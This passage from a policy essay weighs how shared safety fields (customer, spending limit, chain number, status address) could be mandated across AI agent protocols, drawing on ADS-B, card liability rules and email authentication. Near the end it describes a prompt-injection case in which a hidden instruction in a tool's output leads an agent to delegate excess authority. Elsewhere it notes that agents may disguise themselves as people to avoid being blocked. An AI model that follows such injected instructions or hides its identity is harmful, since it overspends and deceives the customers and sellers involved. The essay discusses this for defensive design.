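The biggest gap in the mandate was that the FAA required aircraft to broadcast their positions but didn't require pilots to have equipment that could display them. This gap had nothing to do with the two links. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has long argued for requiring the display equipment, known as ADS-B In, simulated the accident with it on the airliner. The crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision (NTSB, 2026).

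In November 2026, two senators announced that Congress had agreed to require such equipment on civilian aircraft but had not settled the terms for military aircraft (Salina Post, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). That was almost seven years after ADS-B Out became mandatory. A rule for agents could leave the same gap if it required them to send a spending limit but didn't require the seller to check it.

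### Who could act, and what they can't compel

The FAA controls access to the airspace, can order aircraft owners to buy equipment, and pays for the ground stations. For AI agents, these powers are spread among bodies that each reach only some of the companies involved.

#### NIST

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST cited the risk of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" as a reason for the work. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on using existing identity standards for agents, with comments due by 2 April. A series of articles on agent identity began in August, and the second article, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared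 in October.

All of this is voluntary advice, even the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which include notifying the government of incidents.

Federal agencies could give the advice more force by requiring their suppliers to follow a NIST specification. But the government would first have to decide what to require. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

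Private buyers have started to ask for controls. In a February poll of 47 technology vendors, 40% reported having customers explicitly seeking a separate system for governing agents, according to Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026). Vendors who sell such systems may overcount interested customers. Forrester also found no mature standard for moving an agent's identity and permissions between these systems, so buyers who ask for controls today may get ones specific to a single vendor.

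#### The European Union

The EU can go further than NIST, but its standards are late. In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025, with the work still unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

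If the standards bodies miss a deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and no suitable one is expected soon, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. This power is weaker than the FCC's power over radio spectrum because a company can still use another method if it can justify that method as at least equivalent.

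The power also covers only part of what agents do. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs and to let human overseers interrupt them, and common specifications could set out how. But an agent that orders cod is unlikely to count as high-risk, and a stop button in one company's system doesn't cancel the truck that another company's agent has booked.

#### The Agentic AI Foundation

The foundation hosts MCP and A2A, so its projects can add safety requirements to both. A2A's official software already includes a testing kit, as well as kits for six programming languages, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Conformance tests check whether software follows a specification, so they could catch a program that ignores a cancellation, for example, but not one that breaks a rule missing from the specification.

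The gaps that Zheng and Zhang found make this a serious limitation. MCP only recommended asking for consent, for example, and A2A had no rule against an agent passing on more authority than it had received. Software could therefore pass every test and still lack most of the protections the restaurant needs.

The foundation also can't stop a company from releasing software that fails. The Wi-Fi Alliance had more leverage because manufacturers wanted its mark on their products. From March 2006, it certified new products only if they supported WPA2. The foundation could make a similar rule for products that advertise MCP or A2A support. Companies that sell to cautious customers would probably comply, though others could keep using the open-source code without the label.

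#### Card networks

Visa and Mastercard have each announced a design for agent purchases. They could copy the 2015 liability shift by charging a disputed purchase to whichever party left out proof of the customer's permission.

Suppose an agent buys a $1,200 ticket for a traveler who set a limit of $900. If the shop received a signed limit and ignored it, the shop would pay. If the agent's operator never sent the limit, the operator should pay, but it may have no contract with the card network. With chip cards, the networks could move the loss between two parties that both had to follow their rules. For agents, the networks would first have to get operators to accept those rules, perhaps by refusing payment credentials to those that didn't.

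Card rules also don't cover purchases made by bank transfer. The restaurant may well pay its wholesaler by monthly invoice, in which case Visa's and Mastercard's rules wouldn't apply to the cod order.

#### Large websites and cloud firms

A large website can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. Combined with Web Bot Auth, a policy like this could push agent operators to sign their requests, as Gmail's rules pushed email senders to publish DMARC records.

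Gmail can require authentication from every bulk sender, but a website can't turn away every visitor without a signature, because ordinary browsers don't send one. An agent that expects to be blocked can therefore pretend to be a person. Blocking unsigned agents works only if the site can detect the ones posing as people, or if it gives agents a reason to identify themselves, such as faster access or a dependable checkout.

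Even then, a site that required Web Bot Auth would not know whether a customer had approved the purchase.

### Would an early mandate fix a weak design?

A mandate could spread a standard that has security weaknesses, as happened with ADS-B. The auditors warned in 2014 that ADS-B had no encryption to keep messages private and no authentication to prevent fake ones. In principle, an attacker could make a nonexistent aircraft appear on a display. The mandate gave hundreds of thousands of aircraft owners a reason to buy equipment with these weaknesses, and adding digital signatures now would probably mean changing much of that equipment.

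A second source of information limited the danger. In 2014, controllers could use ADS-B to keep aircraft apart only alongside another source, such as radar. A bank could likewise keep its own fraud checks after it starts accepting signed permissions from agents.

The FAA also left room for the technology to improve. It stated the required accuracy as a distance, 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 metres), and accepted equipment built to later versions of the technical standards. After consultation, it dropped a proposed requirement for a second antenna, which air traffic control didn't need. A rule for agents could similarly require, for example, that sellers can verify a spending limit before accepting an order, without prescribing the message format.

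But a rule about results doesn't make systems compatible. Two sellers could each verify limits perfectly, but in formats that the other's customers can't produce. The rule would also need a list of accepted formats, and a way to add better ones and retire those that fail.

The timing of a law also matters. Hardt removed the list of earlier agents from AAuth in September 2026, so a law that had adopted the previous version would have required a field that AAuth's own author no longer wanted. It would be reasonable to wait until several companies have used a design with each other and outside researchers have tried to break it. The drawback is that companies build products around whatever exists in the meantime.

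### Could safety rules shut out rivals?

A company that decides which agents to allow on its website may also sell its own agent. In November 2025, Amazon, which has its own AI shopping assistant, sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity called the action bullying and argued that Amazon wanted to keep showing shoppers advertisements.

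Both sides had a point. A shop has good reasons to want to know when software is making a purchase, but identification also makes it easy to block a competitor, as Amazon could have done if Perplexity's agent had identified itself.

A useful test of an agent standard is whether a newcomer can comply without a competitor's permission. Anyone can publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records without applying to Google. Visa's protocol, by contrast, recognizes only agents that Visa has approved. Approval may catch dishonest operators that a self-service rule would miss, so it isn't always the worse choice. But it needs published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, and the approving company should hold its own agent to the same rules.

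Small companies could still struggle. A required $20,000 security review would cost an agent operator two cents per customer if it has a million customers and $20 per customer if it has a thousand. Basing requirements on transaction size would help, since an agent that can spend $50 doesn't need the same review as one that can spend $50,000.

### Software changes faster, but not by itself

Agent software is far easier to replace than a car radio, which is the best reason to doubt that the earlier delays will happen again.

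| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| ADS-B Out in US aircraft | 9 years 7 months from the final rule to the deadline |
| US card terminals | About 4 years from Visa's announcement to the liability shift, and 9 years for fuel pumps |
| Gmail's rules for bulk senders | 4 months from the announcement to the start |
| A2A's JavaScript kit | 4 months from the version 1.0 specification to the finished kit |

If switching standards takes a $10 software update instead of a new $300 radio, the expected extra cost of choosing early falls from $150 to $5. Companies then have much less reason to wait for one standard to win, and regulators can correct a bad rule sooner.

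People still need a reason to install cheap updates, as the slow spread of DMARC and DNSSEC showed. Rivalry over agent standards may therefore cause shorter delays than it did for car radios, but weak incentives could cause delays just as long.

Updates also have to reach every company in a chain. If 60% of companies have installed a new safety feature, all four companies in a random chain will have it only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). At 90%, the figure is 66%. Companies that share a cloud provider may all update on the same day, which would improve these odds.

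Frequent changes can also cause faults. A2A moved the standard address of Agent Cards in July 2025, and version 1.0 later renamed its commands. The software kits' compatibility mode keeps existing agents working but lets their owners postpone the upgrade. Postponing is fine for a renamed command, but for a safety feature the owners need a date after which others will stop accepting the old version, as senders to Gmail had.

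### Four fields for every protocol

ADS-B's two radios could work together because they carried the same basic facts. Agent protocols could copy this without merging. Suppose that MCP, A2A and the shopping protocols all agreed to carry four safety fields with the same definitions. The cod order would then include:

| Field | In the cod order | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A code that the wholesaler can match to the restaurant's account | Check that the account's owner signed the order |
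| Limit | $4,000 in total, including tax and delivery, valid until Friday | Refuse to go over it |
| Chain number | One random number, repeated in every task the order leads to | Record it and pass it on |
| Status address | A web address that shows whether the order still stands | Check it before any step that is hard to undo |

The restaurant would sign all four fields together, so nobody could attach its signature to a different limit. Gateways would have to pass the fields on unchanged, and a recipient that couldn't use one of them would have to refuse the order. Web certificates already use a similar rule. A program must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize an extension marked "critical".

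Under this rule, the gateway that dropped the $4,000 limit would have rejected the order and sent the restaurant the reason. The restaurant would have had to phone the wholesaler, but it wouldn't have overspent by $800.

The fields would also help with cancellation, because the delivery agent would check the status address before reserving a truck. If the owner canceled after that, someone would still have to cancel the reservation.

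Parts of this already exist in A2A. Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A extensions can add data, requirements and new task states, and that an official example extension adds tracking numbers. This would be harder to do in MCP, because whoever builds a tool also chooses its inputs. Common definitions would save work as the number of protocols grows. If six protocols each wrote limits differently, they would need 30 one-way translations (6 × 5), while a shared field would need none.

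#### Who would pay?

Members of the Agentic AI Foundation could pay for the definitions, the tests and the changes to the software kits. Every seller would also have to connect the fields to its own accounts and ordering system, which would probably cost more.

Suppose this costs the wholesaler $2,000 and it makes a 10% profit on sales. It would recover the cost in about five months if agents that require the fields brought it $50,000 of extra orders a year, but would need ten years if they brought only $2,000. The first sellers are likely to get few extra orders, so they will wait unless somebody helps them.

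A card network could offer a discount, as the Dutch registry did for DNSSEC. If the wholesaler has $1 million in card sales a year, cutting its fee by 0.1 percentage points would save it $1,000 a year and cover the work in two years. The network might recover the money through fewer disputed purchases. For orders paid by invoice, the company that runs the restaurant's agent has the most obvious reason to contribute, since its customers would be safer.

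#### Who would enforce it?

No single body could enforce all four fields. The foundation could refuse to certify software that drops them. Card networks could make a seller pay if it ignored a signed limit, and large marketplaces could refuse orders without one. A legislature could require companies to honor a withdrawn order, much as state laws made websites honor Global Privacy Control. NIST would be a good choice to write the test cases because it doesn't sell agents.

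The order of these steps matters. If marketplaces required the fields before the kits supported them, small agent companies would lose access through no fault of their own. If the kits supported the fields first but no one required them, most sellers would probably ignore them.

#### How it could fail

Agents might send the fields with useless values in them. About a fifth of the domains with DMARC request no action and no reports. An agent company in a hurry could similarly set every limit to $1 million. A marketplace can check that a limit exists, but it can't easily tell whether the customer chose it.

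The checks could also refuse too many good orders. Suppose 3 of a wholesaler's 1,000 monthly orders exceed their limits, and the software catches all three but wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. The wholesaler would lose about 20 sales to prevent three mistakes, and might switch the checks off. Clear definitions of tax, delivery and currency would reduce the errors, but some would remain.

A limit doesn't protect against misuse within it. Zheng and Zhang showed with a model how a hidden instruction in an MCP tool's output could lead an agent to pass on more authority through A2A than it had received. A signed limit would let the next company detect the excess, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from ordering $3,900 of unwanted cod or placing the same order with five wholesalers. To prevent the duplicate orders, the suppliers would have to check a shared running total, which would show its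 operator everything the restaurant bought.

The status address has a milder form of the same privacy problem. Whoever runs it could see which delivery company was asking about the order, and the wholesaler may prefer to keep that secret. The wholesaler could relay the question, but then the delivery company would have to trust the wholesaler's answer.

Finally, the shopping camps might each publish their own version of the fields, with slightly different rules about what counts toward a limit. To catch this early, companies from both camps could send each other 1,000 test orders through at least one gateway, including some over the limit and some canceled halfway. They could then publish how many bad orders got through and how many good ones they refused.
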